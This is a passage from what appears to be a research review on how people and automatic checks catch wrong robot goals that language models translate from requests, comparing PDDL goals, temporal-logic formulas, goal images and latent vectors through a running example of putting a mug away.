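Liang and colleagues also compared people who started from a machine's draft with people who started from nothing. After a participant demonstrated an action by moving the robot's arm, iRoPro could infer the action's preconditions and effects. Participants who received these inferred conditions tended to leave them unchanged, even when the action needed more conditions to work in other situations. Participants who chose the conditions themselves considered all the predicates they thought necessary and added some that they needed only later. They were slower at first but faster in later tasks, so both groups took about the same time overall.

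The conditions belonged to actions, not goals, and an ordinary program had inferred them. Still, this is the best hint these experiments give about how people treat an incomplete draft. A model's `(in mug cupboard)` looks finished, and someone writing the goal from scratch might be more likely to think about the coffee than someone reviewing that draft.

No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have measured how often people notice that a planning goal written by a language model is wrong. *VeriPlan* (Lee, Porfirio and colleagues, 2025) comes closest. It describes an assistant for planning tasks such as cooking for a dinner party or organising a busy week. GPT-4 extracts rules from the user's request, translates them into temporal logic, and then translates the logic back into English. The user ticks the rules that look right or asks for new versions, and a program checks the plan against the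 ticked rules.

Twelve people tried the full system and three versions with parts removed. They rated the full system better, more useful and more satisfying than the version without the rule review. Five mentioned that seeing the rules helped them organise a messy request or check that they hadn't left anything out. In the version without the review, five participants stopped after one or two attempts because the system had misread their requests. People can therefore notice some wrong rules, but Lee and colleagues did not count how many they missed.

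The English version can also hide a mistake. One of the example rules that Lee and colleagues give to the model is that the meatballs can't be cooked until their ingredients are properly mixed. The formula beside it is:

$$\mathbf{G}\,(\neg\,\mathrm{brownMeatballs}\;\mathbf{U}\;\mathrm{mixingMeatballIngredients})$$

Without the $\mathbf{G}$, this formula would be close to the English sentence. But $\mathbf{G}$ makes the rule apply at every moment, including after the mixing is over. The cook must then wait for the next mixing before browning anything, so the formula allows browning the meatballs only while mixing the ingredients. If the model translated it back into the original sentence, nearly everyone would approve the formula.

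*Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) also raises the problem of checking, as *VeriPlan* does. It treats evaluation by non-experts as a central challenge, because a formula can be valid and still not mean what the person intended. To help, it considers a short explanation from the model that links each part of the request to a part of the formula, and a program that draws a formula as a timeline. The timeline seems safer for a case like the meatballs, because the program draws it from the formula rather than from the model's account of what the formula means.

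Other recent experiments collected opinions on specifications without measuring whether people found the errors. For *SpecSyn* (2026), 17 graduate students rated 70 specifications of computer functions, most of them written by programs, and gave SpecSyn's about the same ratings as the reference versions. Either the specifications were equally good or the students couldn't tell the difference. In *From Law to Gherkin* (2025), ten people assessed specifications that language models had written from food-safety regulations, and 64 of their 105 comments pointed out possible problems. Without a list of the actual errors, we can't tell how many they missed. *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners* (2025) asked people to judge plans, not goals.

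*Distill* (Li and Porfirio, 2026) had a correct answer to compare with, because it gave participants a two-part goal: a patient must have ibuprofen, and a doctor must have an X-ray file. The participants described the task in English and then built a list of steps for a hospital robot. An ordinary program removed steps that the robot could work out for itself, and the participants reviewed the shorter list.

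Of the 28 lists that Li and Porfirio analysed, seven failed to achieve at least one of the goal's two parts, and the number was still seven after participants reviewed their lists. Participants seem to have overlooked the missing conditions, though the design of the review pages may partly explain the result. On those pages, people could keep, restore or remove steps and decide whether only the outcome of a step mattered, but they could not add a step. To do that, they had to go back to an earlier page, which some found awkward. The result still shows that people can leave out half of a two-part goal minutes after reading it.

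A later paper, *Do You Even Know What I Want?* (2026), gives a model a robot's incomplete goals and the plan a person expects the robot to follow, then asks it to list everything the person probably wanted. A comparable test for people would show them a request and a model's goal, omit a literal from some of the goals, and count how often they approved incomplete goals and rejected complete ones. The requests would have to matter to the participants, because someone who doesn't care about the result has no reason to think of what the goal leaves out.

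## Which checks and dialogues catch a wrong goal before the robot moves?

Before the robot moves, a system can check a goal automatically or ask the person to confirm or correct it, or do both. Automatic checks are good at catching goals that a planner can't use, but they often miss usable goals with the wrong meaning. People have a better chance of catching those if they see the goal in plain English or judge examples of what it allows. No method here reliably identifies a requirement that the request leaves out, such as emptying the mug.

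### Five checks on the mug goal

Rosa and colleagues put each problem file through five checks:

1. A parser rejects broken syntax.
2. A vocabulary and type check compares the file with the domain file. It looks for undeclared objects, unknown predicates, and predicates with the wrong number or type of objects.
3. A planner looks for a plan.
4. A plan validator steps through the plan to confirm that every action is possible and that the final state satisfies the goal.
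5. A language model, the critic, compares the file with the English request.

Suppose the person says "put the mug away" and wants the mug emptied and in the cupboard. Each check catches some wrong goals and passes others:

| Check | A wrong goal it catches | A wrong goal it passes |
|---|---|---|
| Parser | `(in mug cupboard` | `(stored mug)` |
| Vocabulary and type check | `(stored mug)` | `(and (holding mug) (in mug cupboard))` |
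| Planner | `(and (holding mug) (in mug cupboard))` | `(in mug sink)` |
| Plan validator | `(in mug sink)`, if someone else's plan puts the mug in the cupboard | `(in mug sink)`, if the planner made the plan for this goal |
| Model critic | `(in glass cupboard)` | `(in mug cupboard)` |

The validator can expose a wrong goal only if the plan comes from an independent source, such as the person. In Rosa and colleagues' pipeline, the plan comes from a planner that was given the wrong goal. In every run they report, the share of files with a valid plan was the same as the share with any plan, so the validator seems to have caught nothing.

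Only the critic uses the English request, so only it can catch a goal that names the glass when the person asked for the mug. But it is prompted not to speculate about hidden intent and to accept a file that fits one reasonable reading of the request. A critic that follows those instructions should accept `(in mug cupboard)`, and might also accept `(in mug sink)`. Looser instructions might lead it to mention the coffee, but probably also to reject more acceptable goals.

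### Accepted files that don't match the reference

If a check fails, the pipeline sends the draft back to the model with the error messages and the critic's comments, and prompts it to make the smallest edits that would fix the problems. The model gets up to three attempts, but the loop stops early if the file passes all five checks or the model returns the same file twice. In the main tests, GPT-4.1-mini both wrote the files and acted as the critic.

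Rosa and colleagues then compared the final files with reference files that the loop never used. For 60 Planetarium problems, they could apply that benchmark's equivalence test, which accepts any file that describes the same task. With one worked example in the prompt, the loop accepted 58.3% of the files, up from 51.7% before repairs, but only 41.7% were equivalent to the reference, up from 40.0%. The loop accepted a file that didn't match in 20% of cases, so about a third of the accepted files failed the stricter equivalence test.

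Repairs could also make the files less accurate. On problems about depots, deliveries and satellites, when no worked example was given, the share of files that matched the reference fell from 66.7% to 56.7% during the repairs.

A file can be faithful to the request and still not match the reference, because the English may have more than one reasonable reading or the benchmark may be faulty. Vaccarino, La Malfa and colleagues (2026), in *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis*, found that half of Planetarium's floor-tile test problems, 3,086 in all, have descriptions that contradict their reference files. The descriptions give the robot's own name where its tile should be, and they reverse every statement about which tile is above or to the right of another. A model that translates such a description faithfully gets no credit. Rosa and colleagues' sample probably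 contained few of these problems, since Claude Opus 4.7 eventually matched every reference in it. But older scores on the whole test set, such as GPT-4o's 24.8%, may be somewhat too low.

Rosa and colleagues tested the critic without relying on references by comparing 24 files with their English descriptions by hand. The critic agreed with their judgement in 13 cases, about as often as random guessing would. It accepted three unfaithful files and rejected eight faithful ones. However, 24 hand-picked cases are too few to estimate an error rate.

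One request was for a rover to deliver soil data and recharge as few times as possible. The critic wrongly accepted a file that had the right goal but no instruction to minimise recharging. In another mistake, it rejected a correct file because a crate was both "clear" and on top of another crate. The critic treated this as a contradiction, but in that domain "clear" only means that nothing is on top of the crate.

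GPT-4.1-mini is a small model, and the stronger models wrote far better files. When GPT-5.5 had no worked example, four of its final files for 59 Planetarium problems weren't equivalent to the reference, and the loop accepted all four. With an example, the loop rejected only one of 58 files, which was equivalent to its reference, and accepted the one file that wasn't. These few cases suggest that the checks add little once the model rarely makes obvious mistakes.

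Opus 4.7 had better results. Without an example, two of its 60 first drafts weren't equivalent, but all 60 were after repairs. With an example, the loop rejected five first drafts although only one was wrong, and all 60 files were equivalent after repairs.

The gap was much wider on problems with numbers and durations. Without an example, the loop accepted 98.3% of GPT-5.5's files and 93.3% of Opus 4.7's, but only 6.7% and 25.0% matched the reference under the simpler comparison, which can mark correct files as wrong. Rosa and colleagues didn't audit the critic for either stronger model.

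### Feedback from planners and fixed rules

Other repair loops don't use a critic. In *Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) turn error messages from a validator and a planner into instructions for small edits. In one example, a delivery problem has the right package, truck and destination but lacks the fact that a road connects two places. The planner can't find a plan, the feedback identifies the missing connection, and the model adds it.

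The loop stops once the planner can solve the problem, or after five rounds. It can therefore fix a semantic error only if the error makes the problem unsolvable. If the kitchen file lacked `(hand-empty)`, the robot could never pick anything up, so planning would fail and the loop would try to correct the file. But if the goal lacks `(empty mug)`, the planner can still solve the problem, so the loop never starts.

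Most of the improvement in Jiang and colleagues' tests came from training the models on examples. For Llama 3.1 8B, training raised the share of readable files that the planner could solve from 9.7% to 80.1%, and the loop then raised it to 80.7%. For GPT-OSS-20B, training lowered the share from 37.5% to 29.7%, and the loop brought it back to 37.6%.

Vaccarino and colleagues' system, DRAGO, uses fixed rules to decide what needs repair and whether to keep the result. For planning problems, it starts with the usual syntax and vocabulary checks. It then tests each goal literal in a simplified world where actions never make anything false. If the robot can't achieve a literal even there, the literal is impossible. DRAGO also runs a short search for goals whose literals are possible separately but not together, such as holding the mug and having it in the cupboard.

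One rule does use the English request, comparing any numbers in it with the number of objects in the file. It would catch a file that lists only one mug when the request is "put both mugs away". This checks slightly more than the file's form, but it wouldn't help with "put the mug away".

DRAGO keeps a repair only if it reduces the total weight of the errors that the rules find, so it breaks far fewer correct files than a model reviewing its own work. Across planning, logic and constraint problems, self-review broke 11.8% of the initially correct files, while DRAGO broke 1.3%. On the planning problems alone, self-review fixed 159 files and broke 254, while DRAGO fixed 104 and broke 12.

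Vaccarino and colleagues acknowledge that the rules can't detect a missing goal condition if the file still runs. In 600 first attempts by Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 at planning problems, 187 files were wrong, and all of them ran. The faulty floor-tile descriptions account for 116 of these, and the other 71 were the models' own mistakes.

Feedback from a planner can lead a model to remove a requirement the person wanted. Suppose the goal is `(and (in mug cupboard) (empty mug))` and the domain has no action for emptying a mug. The planner fails, and the easiest way to make the problem solvable is to delete `(empty mug)`. Jiang and colleagues' system asks the model to preserve the meaning but doesn't separately check that it did. DRAGO rejects any repair that leaves the goal with fewer literals. That would protect `(empty mug)`, but it would also prevent deleting `(holding mug)`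 from `(and (holding mug) (in mug cupboard))`, which is the obvious repair to that goal.

Both approaches therefore mainly address whether a goal is well formed and can be solved. Proving that a translation is correct is an open problem, according to the survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026). Until someone solves it, the person who made the request is the best source on what the request meant.

### Correcting PDDL in plain English

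*Leveraging Pre-trained Large Language Models to Construct and Utilize World Models* (Guan, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2023) showed early on that people could correct PDDL without writing any. GPT-4 wrote the preconditions and effects of 41 actions and an English description of each new predicate. The system could then present the actions in English, and GPT-4 edited the PDDL in response to comments. One comment was that the robot should no longer be able to pick up an item after mashing it.

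GPT-4 needed 59 comments to correct 56 factual errors. One of the three extra comments repeated an earlier correction, and the other two addressed new errors that GPT-4 had introduced. GPT-3.5 did not correct every error and sometimes added new ones.

The experiment shows that GPT-4 could act on a correction, but graduate students who knew PDDL found the errors, so it doesn't show whether an ordinary user would know what to correct. The corrections were to actions in the domain file, not to goals. Someone has to correct an action only once, whereas every request produces a new goal that could be wrong. When Guan and colleagues used the corrected actions to plan 48 tasks, all the remaining failures came from errors in translating the goals.

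### Questions before the translation

A system can also ask about an unclear request before it writes a goal. For the mug, it might ask "Should it go in the cupboard or the sink?" and "Should I empty it first?" The second question would bring up the coffee directly, which none of the automatic checks can do. But the system has to generate that question, and answering questions about every possible detail would be more work for the user than putting the mug away.

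Barnaby, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Choose, Don't Label*, use multiple-choice questions to clarify what a program should do. Each question offers a few descriptions of possible behaviour. They prefer this to asking people to label examples as right or wrong, because people often mislabel them.

Even after a person's answer clears up the request, the model may translate it into the wrong goal. The person might answer "the cupboard, and yes, empty it", and the model might still write `(and (in glass cupboard) (empty mug))`. *Feedback Makes Perfect* (Ye and Yin, 2026) makes this argument for checking the formula after the model writes it.

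### Translating the goal back into English

Ye and Yin's system translates a request into signal temporal logic (STL), then translates the formula back into English. The person either accepts the English version or explains what is wrong with it, in which case the system tries again, for up to ten rounds. In one example, someone wanted a blind to stay closed for the next five minutes, but the model wrote $\mathbf{F}$ ("at some point") instead of $\mathbf{G}$ ("throughout"). In the English version, the blind would be closed at some point in the next 300 seconds, which made the mistake obvious to someone who had never seen STL.

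In the main tests, on 500 requests, a language model played the user. With Qwen3.8-Max as the translator, corrections raised the share of acceptable formulas from 88.6% to 99.2%, with an average of 0.19 corrections per request. In a separate comparison, the same model reached 99.5% with specific feedback and 89.9% when told only that the formula was wrong. Experts reviewed 634 of the accepted formulas and found 629 correct.

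Ye and Yin also ran 280 sessions with real users, who accepted a formula in 202 of them. They did not report how many of those formulas were correct, and they note that a user's acceptance doesn't prove a formula is correct. All seven models in this test received the same 40 requests, so the participants were probably checking formulas against requests that someone else had written.

A back-translation can fail to reveal a mistake if the same model translates in both directions. Let $F$ turn a request $r$ into a goal and let $B$ turn the goal back into English. The person sees $B(F(r))$ and compares it with $r$. If $B$ reverses whatever mistake $F$ made, then

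$$B(F(r)) = r,$$

and the person sees exactly what they asked for, even though the planner will do something else.

Suppose the request is "put the glass on the plate" and the domain file defines `(on ?x ?y)` as "x is on top of y". A model that reverses the arguments writes `(on plate glass)`. When asked to explain this goal, it reverses them again and outputs "the glass is on the plate". The person therefore approves the goal, and the robot puts the plate on the glass.

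A mistake in the formula can also stay hidden if the model explaining it sees the original request, because the model may repeat the request instead. Ye and Yin avoid this by showing only the formula to the model that translates it back into words. In a separate test of 400 cases, their method combined back-translations from three models and agreed with expert judgements 99.5% of the time. Having a model compare the request with the formula directly produced agreement at most 94.4% of the time. Using several models should make it less likely that a mistake in back-translation cancels out one in the formula, but the models may have learned the same misconceptions from similar training data.

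A program can back-translate simple PDDL goals without a model. The person who defines `on` also writes the template "x is on top of y", and the program fills in the object names. It would display `(on plate glass)` as "the plate is on top of the glass", regardless of how the model interpreted `on`. This works only if the template matches how the robot tests the predicate.

Even a perfect back-translation of `(in mug cupboard)` is only "the mug is in the cupboard". It's accurate, and it doesn't mention the coffee.

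### Choosing between outcomes

*Meaningful Human-in-the-Loop Checking of GenAI Synthesis for Restricted Languages* (Prasad, Austen and colleagues, 2026) describes PICK, a method in which people judge examples, so they never have to read a formula. A model writes several candidate formulas, usually about four. A program finds situations that some candidates allow and others don't, and the person accepts or rejects each situation.

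For "put the mug away", suppose there are two candidates:

```
A:  (in mug cupboard)
B:  (and (in mug cupboard) (empty mug))
```

Let $S(A)$ and $S(B)$ be the sets of final states that satisfy them. The program looks for examples in the differences between these sets. A allows 32 states in the kitchen, and B allows the 16 of those in which the mug is empty. Therefore

$$|S(A) \setminus S(B)| = 16, \qquad S(B) \setminus S(A) = \emptyset.$$

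In all 16 states that only A allows, the mug is in the cupboard with coffee in it, so any example that distinguishes the candidates must show this.

When one candidate is stricter than the other, PICK can pair an example that both allow with one that only the looser candidate allows. If the person accepts an example, each remaining candidate gets a vote in favour if it allows the example and a vote against if it forbids it. If the person rejects an example, the candidates that allow it get a vote against, and the others get no vote. By default, two votes against eliminate a candidate, and the winner needs at least one vote in favour.

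Two rounds might go as follows, with the glass on the table throughout. The last two columns give the running totals for and against.

| Final state shown | Person's answer | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty mug in cupboard, plate on table | Accept | 1 for, 0 against | 1 for, 0 against |
| Full mug in cupboard, plate on table | Reject | 1 for, 1 against | 1 for, 0 against |
| Empty mug in cupboard, plate in sink | Accept | 2 for, 1 against | 2 for, 0 against |
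| Full mug in cupboard, plate in sink | Reject | 2 for, 2 against | 2 for, 0 against |

The vote against A from the second row still counts, and the last answer adds another, so A is eliminated and B wins. The person has added the requirement about the coffee without mentioning it in the request or reading any PDDL. If they had wanted the coffee kept, they would have accepted the full mugs, and B would have lost.

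The reason for a rejection can be unclear. If an example showed a full mug in the cupboard and the plate on the floor, the person might reject it because of the plate, but the rejection would still count as a vote against A. If the person also rejected two examples with an empty mug and the plate on the floor, B would be eliminated too. PICK would then report that no candidate fits, which is useful because neither goal protects the plate. But the plate's position doesn't distinguish A from B, so the program has no reason to look for such examples.

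Prasad and colleagues tested PICK on text patterns, access-control policies and linear temporal logic (LTL), but not on PDDL goals. The method needs a language in which a program can combine and negate formulas, check whether two are equivalent, and generate examples. Goals about a fixed list of objects should meet these requirements, though the program would also have to avoid generating physically impossible states as examples.

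In the test on text patterns, each group had 50 people. One group chose from a list of candidates, and two groups classified examples, one with the list in view and one without it. For a pattern about words made of the letters a and b, 22% of the first group chose correctly, compared with 60% and 72% of the others. For a pattern about dates, every candidate was wrong. In the first group, 26% realised this, while 70% and 66% of those who classified examples eliminated every candidate. The differences on the other two patterns were smaller and mostly not significant.

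Using PICK, a mostly untrained group reached the right LTL formula 56% of the time. In two earlier studies, people who knew LTL were right 43% and 44% of the time on the same problems. The comparison favors PICK because its candidates always included a correct formula, while the trained people had to write their own.

Classifying examples also takes effort. *Eventually, Understanding*, a talk by Prasad, Greenman and colleagues about the same LTL experiment, reports a median of 8 classifications with three candidates and 13 with nine. That effort seems reasonable for a rule the robot will follow every day, but excessive for a single task such as moving one mug.

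PICK's examples can differ over the coffee only if at least one candidate goal includes a condition about it. If a model writes four goals and none includes `(empty mug)`, the examples will differ in other ways. Prasad and colleagues suggest using several models, or having a program alter a candidate to produce new ones. For PDDL goals, a program could go through the domain file and add each literal about the mug to a candidate in turn. This would produce `(empty mug)` without any information about coffee, as long as the domain file defines the predicate.

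## What can a person see and correct in a goal image or a latent goal?

A person can see in a goal image where things should end up, but not which details the robot will try to match or what is behind a closed door. A person can see almost nothing by looking directly at a latent goal, so correcting it usually means changing the image or words that the network computed it from.

Here is "put the mug away" in all three forms:

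```
symbolic goal   (in mug cupboard)

goal image      a photograph of the kitchen: cupboard open, mug on
                its shelf, plate and glass on the table

latent goal     [0.31, -1.27, 0.08, 2.45, ...]
```

The numbers in the vector are invented, but real ones look no more informative.

To photograph the goal, somebody first has to put the mug in the cupboard. Cui, Niekum and colleagues (2022) object in *Can Foundation Models Perform Zero-Shot Task Specification For Robot Manipulation?* that this defeats the purpose of having a robot. Image models can now avoid this by generating the picture from the current camera view and the request. But a generated picture is a translation of the request, so it can be wrong in the same way as a formula that a language model writes.

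### How a robot pursues a picture

Some robots use a policy, a neural network that takes the latest camera images and the goal image and outputs the next movement. Engineers can train one on recorded demonstrations by treating the last frame of each recording as the goal. In *RT-Sketch*, Sundaresan, Vuong and colleagues (2024) trained a policy this way on about 80,000 demonstrations. Such a policy never lists what the goal image requires, so a person has nothing to check between the image and the robot's movements.

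Other robots search for a plan with a world model, a network that predicts the results of actions. An encoder $f$ turns the goal image $o_g$ into a vector $z_g = f(o_g)$. For each candidate sequence of $H$ actions, the world model predicts the vector $\hat{z}_{H+1}$ that the encoder would produce afterwards. The planner chooses the sequence whose prediction is closest to the goal:

$$a^*_{1:H} = \arg\min_{a_{1:H}} \big\lVert \hat{z}_{H+1} - z_g \big\rVert_2^2.$$

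To compute this distance, the planner subtracts one vector from the other, squares each difference and adds up the squares. *Long-Horizon Planning with Latent World Models via Graph Anchors* (Sakib, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical search, in which the planner samples 300 action sequences, keeps the 30 with the smallest distances, samples new ones similar to those, and repeats this 30 times. The robot carries out the best sequence, takes a new picture and plans again.

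This search picks the candidate closest to the goal, so it always returns a result, even when the goal is impossible. A symbolic planner would find no plan for an impossible goal, which at least alerts the person.

### When the plate outweighs the mug

Suppose an encoder produces only three numbers, which depend respectively on the mug's position, the plate's position and how much coffee is visible. (Real encoders produce far more numbers, and each rarely depends on just one feature of the scene.) Somebody empties the mug, reaches past the plate to put the mug in the cupboard, and takes the goal photograph. The encoder converts the photograph to the vector (5, 7, 0). The next day the mug is back on the table, full, and the plate is where it was in the photograph.

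| Predicted outcome | Vector | Squared distance from the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing moves | (2, 7, 1) | 9 + 0 + 1 = 10 |
| Plate moved aside, full mug still on the table | (2, 1, 1) | 9 + 36 + 1 = 46 |
| Full mug in the cupboard, plate left aside | (5, 1, 1) | 0 + 36 + 1 = 37 |
| Empty mug in the cupboard, plate left aside | (5, 1, 0) | 0 + 36 + 0 = 36 |
| Full mug in the cupboard, plate back in place | (5, 7, 1) | 0 + 0 + 1 = 1 |
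| Empty mug in the cupboard, plate back in place | (5, 7, 0) | 0 |

The person doesn't care where on the table the plate ends up, so the fourth outcome would be fine. But its distance is 36, compared with 10 for doing nothing. If the planner doesn't plan far enough ahead to include putting the plate back, the robot stays still. Even if it does, it ranks a full mug with the plate in place above an empty mug with the plate elsewhere. The photograph shows an empty mug, but the distance gives that detail very little weight.

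The robot also has to move the plate before it can reach the mug, which raises the distance from 10 to 46. *Aim Short to Reach Far* (2026) attributes the failure of such planners on distant goals to this kind of detour, where the robot may have to move away from the goal before it can reach it.

Sakib and colleagues measured how much irrelevant changes affect the distances computed with real encoders. In nine simulated tasks with objects, they moved the robot's hand and the object independently. Shifting only the hand by 5 cm changed the distance 2.6 to 14 times as much as leaving only the object off target. With raw pixels instead of encoders, the ratio was 6.3 to 35. The robot filled about half of the image but accounted for 72% to 79% of the squared distance.

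They then tested the planner on six of these tasks with an exact simulator, which ruled out prediction errors. It solved none of 72 episodes. When they replaced the final goal image with a frame from 20 steps ahead in a recorded demonstration, the planner solved 65 using the same distance measure. The final goal images were correct, so a person inspecting them would have found nothing to fix.

A pair of pictures, one before and one after, can reduce the problem because it shows more about what should change. Cui and colleagues compared the change between two goal pictures with the change in the robot's own scene, using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two changes point in the same direction. In the kitchen, the requested change is (5, 7, 0) − (2, 7, 1) = (3, 0, −1). Putting the empty mug away and leaving the plate aside scores 0.47, so it now beats doing nothing, which produces no change.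 But the full mug with the plate back in place scores 0.95, because the plate still affects the score more than the coffee does.

### What the picture fixes by accident, and what it hides

A photograph of the mug on the shelf also shows the direction of the handle, the plate's exact position, the daylight and an open cupboard door, none of which was part of the request. Unlike `(in mug cupboard)`, the photograph rules out leaving the plate on the floor, but only because it happens to show the plate on the table. A robot that follows the photograph closely may waste time putting the plate back in that exact spot.

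Closing the door before taking the photograph creates the opposite problem. Suppose the picture shows a closed cupboard and the plate and glass on the table, but not the sink or the floor. The mug could be in the cupboard, in the sink or on the floor, and it could be full or empty. All six states fit the picture, but the person wants only one. A vector computed from that picture can't distinguish them either, whereas `(in mug cupboard)` requires the mug to be inside whether or not the door is closed.

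Batra, Chang and colleagues (2020) noted both limits in *Rearrangement*, a proposal for testing household robots. If a goal image leaves an object out of view, many placements of that object count as correct, and images make it hard to specify that one object should be inside another. They suggest using a video or choosing camera positions that reveal what matters. A photograph from above with the cupboard door open would show that the mug is inside and empty, but it would also make the open door part of the goal, much like the unwanted literal `(open cupboard)`.

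Dragging objects around in a picture has the same difficulty with containers. *ImageInThat* (Mahadevan, Mutlu and colleagues, 2025) lets people instruct a robot by editing images of a kitchen. A person can drag an orange onto a bowl, but the result looks the same whether the orange is meant to be in the bowl or just in front of it. The program therefore adds a caption that states the relation in words, such as "Move the orange from the counter into the bowl."

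### Leaving the plate out of a sketch

*RT-Sketch* tested hand-drawn goal pictures that show a robot what matters by including only the relevant objects. Sundaresan and colleagues compared a policy that took these sketches with one that took goal photographs and one that took instructions in English.

On ordinary tasks such as moving one object near another or closing a drawer, the sketch policy did about as well as the photograph and English policies. The photograph policy kept retrying in 7% to 40% of attempts, depending on the task, because it tried to match small details. It sometimes knocked things off the table or undid its own progress. The English policy kept retrying on only one of the six tasks, in 6% of attempts.

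Sundaresan and colleagues then repeated 15 of the tests with five to nine extra objects on the table. The photograph policy retried excessively in 67% of attempts and left objects an average of 7.95 pixels from their targets, compared with 13% and 4.78 pixels for the sketch policy. The photograph policy often picked up the wrong object, put it down and picked it up again.

Another test used 15 ambiguous instructions, such as moving an apple near "the orange" when there were several oranges. The average error was 8.03 pixels with English and 4.45 with a sketch. These policies are from 2024, and newer models would probably understand some of the instructions better. But no model can tell from the words alone which of two identical oranges a person means, and a drawing shows which one.

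Both picture-based policies had trouble setting cans and bottles upright. They tended to put the object in the right place and stop without turning it. The goal picture was right, and a person looking at it would have expected an upright can.

An omission in a sketch can also be ambiguous. If the drawing has no plate, the person may not care about the plate or may want it removed. The policy in *RT-Sketch* mostly ignored objects that the sketch left out, as its designers intended, but a person can't see that rule in the drawing. PDDL, by contrast, has a fixed rule for missing literals.

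### What pictures do better than formulas

A goal image doesn't require a vocabulary of predicates, so a person could drag the banana to a spot near the other fruit without anyone defining `near`. Six evenly spaced plates are easier to draw than to describe with literals. People can also judge a layout at a glance, without learning which argument of `on` comes first.

Batra and colleagues call goal images convenient and informative. They describe goals made of predicates as useful for systems but "not necessarily a natural interface for humans".

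Pictures can also guide a robot's movements better than words. Chatterjee, Shrirao and colleagues (2026), in *Goal Images Are Control Targets*, used a simulated table and a policy called GR-MG that accepts text with or without a goal image. They chained up to five simple steps together and generated a new image for each step. The percentages of successful attempts were:

| Steps in a row | Image and text | Text only |
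|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.1 | 59.0 |
| 2 | 59.7 | 37.8 |
| 3 | 47.3 | 13.1 |
| 4 | 36.8 | 2.0 |
| 5 | 30.9 | 0.2 |

For a single step, the generated images worked almost as well as real photographs of the outcome, which led to success 73.6% of the time. The images did much better than text, but the text was an English instruction to a policy, not a symbolic goal for a planner. The benefit also depends on the policy. With the same images, a second policy, GHIL-Glue, succeeded 29.2% of the time for a single step and never for five steps.

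Chatterjee and colleagues' image generator, SGE-Goal, marks where the object is now, predicts a second mark for where the object should go, and then generates the new image using both marks. During training, a penalty discourages changes outside the marked areas. Without the second mark, success on five steps fell from 30.9% to 3.5%.

The two marks could also help a person. For the mug, one would cover the mug on the table and the other a patch of the cupboard shelf, so a wrong destination would be easier to spot than in a full picture. Nobody seems to have tested this on people. The marks also couldn't show that the mug should be empty.

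A goal image can look good and still be a poor goal for a robot. Chatterjee and colleagues ranked nine image generators by image quality and by how often the robot succeeded using their images. Success correlated at about 0.9 with whether the generator chose the right object and put it in the right place, but at no more than 0.25 with photorealism. Images from Gemini 3 Pro Image, a large commercial model, scored best on one overall measure of editing quality, but the robot completed five steps with them only 4.4% of the time.

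Someone checking a generated goal image should ignore the lighting and check that the right object is in the right place, then look for changes that nobody requested. General image editors sometimes add objects or alter the rest of the scene. If the editor removes a glass from the kitchen table, the glass's absence becomes part of the robot's goal, and the person has to notice that it is missing from an otherwise convincing picture.

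*PROVE* (2026), a method for judging whether a robot has finished a household task, uses a generated picture more cautiously. A model uses the picture to make written conditions more precise, for instance that an object must be fully inside a container and that the robot must have let go of it. The prompt includes a warning that the picture shows only one possible outcome and may contain errors. A person can correct a condition like "fully inside" without changing the picture.

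### Correcting one thing at a time

The three versions of the mug request differ most in how easily a person or a program can isolate one part:

| | `(in mug cupboard)` | Photograph of the mug on the shelf | Vector computed from the photograph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixes by accident | Nothing beyond its one literal | The plate's position, the handle's direction, the open door | Whatever the encoder keeps of those details |
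| Leaves open | The coffee, the plate and the glass | Anything out of view, and which visible details matter | The same, plus whatever the encoder discards |
| A person can read | The required relation, if they know what `in` means | The layout | Almost nothing without another program |
| A person can edit alone | One literal | One object, with a suitable editor | No part with a known meaning |
| A program can check | Syntax, vocabulary and whether a plan exists | Which objects a vision model detects, and where | The vector's length, and its distance from other vectors |

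If the domain has the predicate, a person can add the missing requirement to the formula by writing `(empty mug)`, without changing anything else. In a photograph, they would have to paint out the coffee, which may not be visible if the photo was taken from the side. ImageInThat stores each object as a separate layer over the background, so moving the mug doesn't disturb the plate. A general image editor that regenerates the whole picture might change the plate too.

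Even a clean edit to a picture can lead the robot to take extra actions. Mahadevan and colleagues gave GPT-4o a series of edited pictures and asked it to write the robot's program. In one task, the person wanted an orange washed in a bowl in the sink. The program succeeded in eight of ten attempts, but in six of the ten it also moved a second orange into another bowl. In a task to stack doughnuts on a plate, three of the ten programs included instructions to rearrange the spoons. GPT-4o is an old model, and newer ones may detect changes between pictures more reliably. But the mistake is still easy to make with pictures, because the model has to work out which differences the person intended.

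To correct a vector, a person can usually only change the picture and encode it again. But engineers can read some of what the vector contains by training a probe, a small program that predicts a fact about the scene from the vector. In a simulated task with a T-shaped block, Sakib and colleagues' probe recovered the block's position almost perfectly ($R^2 = 0.98$) and its angle nearly as well ($R^2 = 0.92$). A similar probe for the kitchen could show that the mug is on the shelf.

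A probe detects only what engineers trained it to detect, so someone has to think of the coffee first. Even a correct reading doesn't show how the planner will use the information. In *The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (2026), a probe's distances correlated with the true ones at 0.99 in a simulated world with two rooms. But the planner reached only 26% of distant goals when it used the raw distance between vectors, compared with 88% when it used the probe's positions. The raw distance was slightly shorter between places on opposite sides of the wall than between equally distant places in the same room.

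Showing a person the recorded frames that the robot is aiming for may be more practical. Sakib and colleagues' planner, Graph Anchors, replaces a distant goal with a nearby frame on a route to it, taken from the world model's training data. In a maze with goals 200 steps away, this raised success from 13% to 85%. Every intermediate target is a real frame, so a designer could display it. In a kitchen, though, the frame might come from another day, with different dishes on the table, and the person would have to guess which differences affect what the robot does.

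### Grounded World Model

Li, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded World Model*, still search with a world model, but give the goal as an instruction instead of an image. They start from a model trained to match videos with descriptions. Its encoder $E$ turns video into vectors, and its readout $B$ turns those vectors, or text, into a summary vector of length 1. A predictor $P$ learns to predict the vectors $E$ would produce if the robot carried out a given movement.

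Let $o$ be the current camera image, $\ell$ the instruction and $R(a)$ a sequence of drawings of the robot arm making movement $a$. The cost of that movement is

$$C(a) = -\big\langle B\big(P(E(o, R(a)))\big),\; B\big(\ell, E(o)\big) \big\rangle.$$

The angle brackets denote an inner product, which equals cosine similarity for vectors of length 1. The planner chooses the movement with the lowest cost, so the robot makes the movement it predicts will look most like a video of the instruction.

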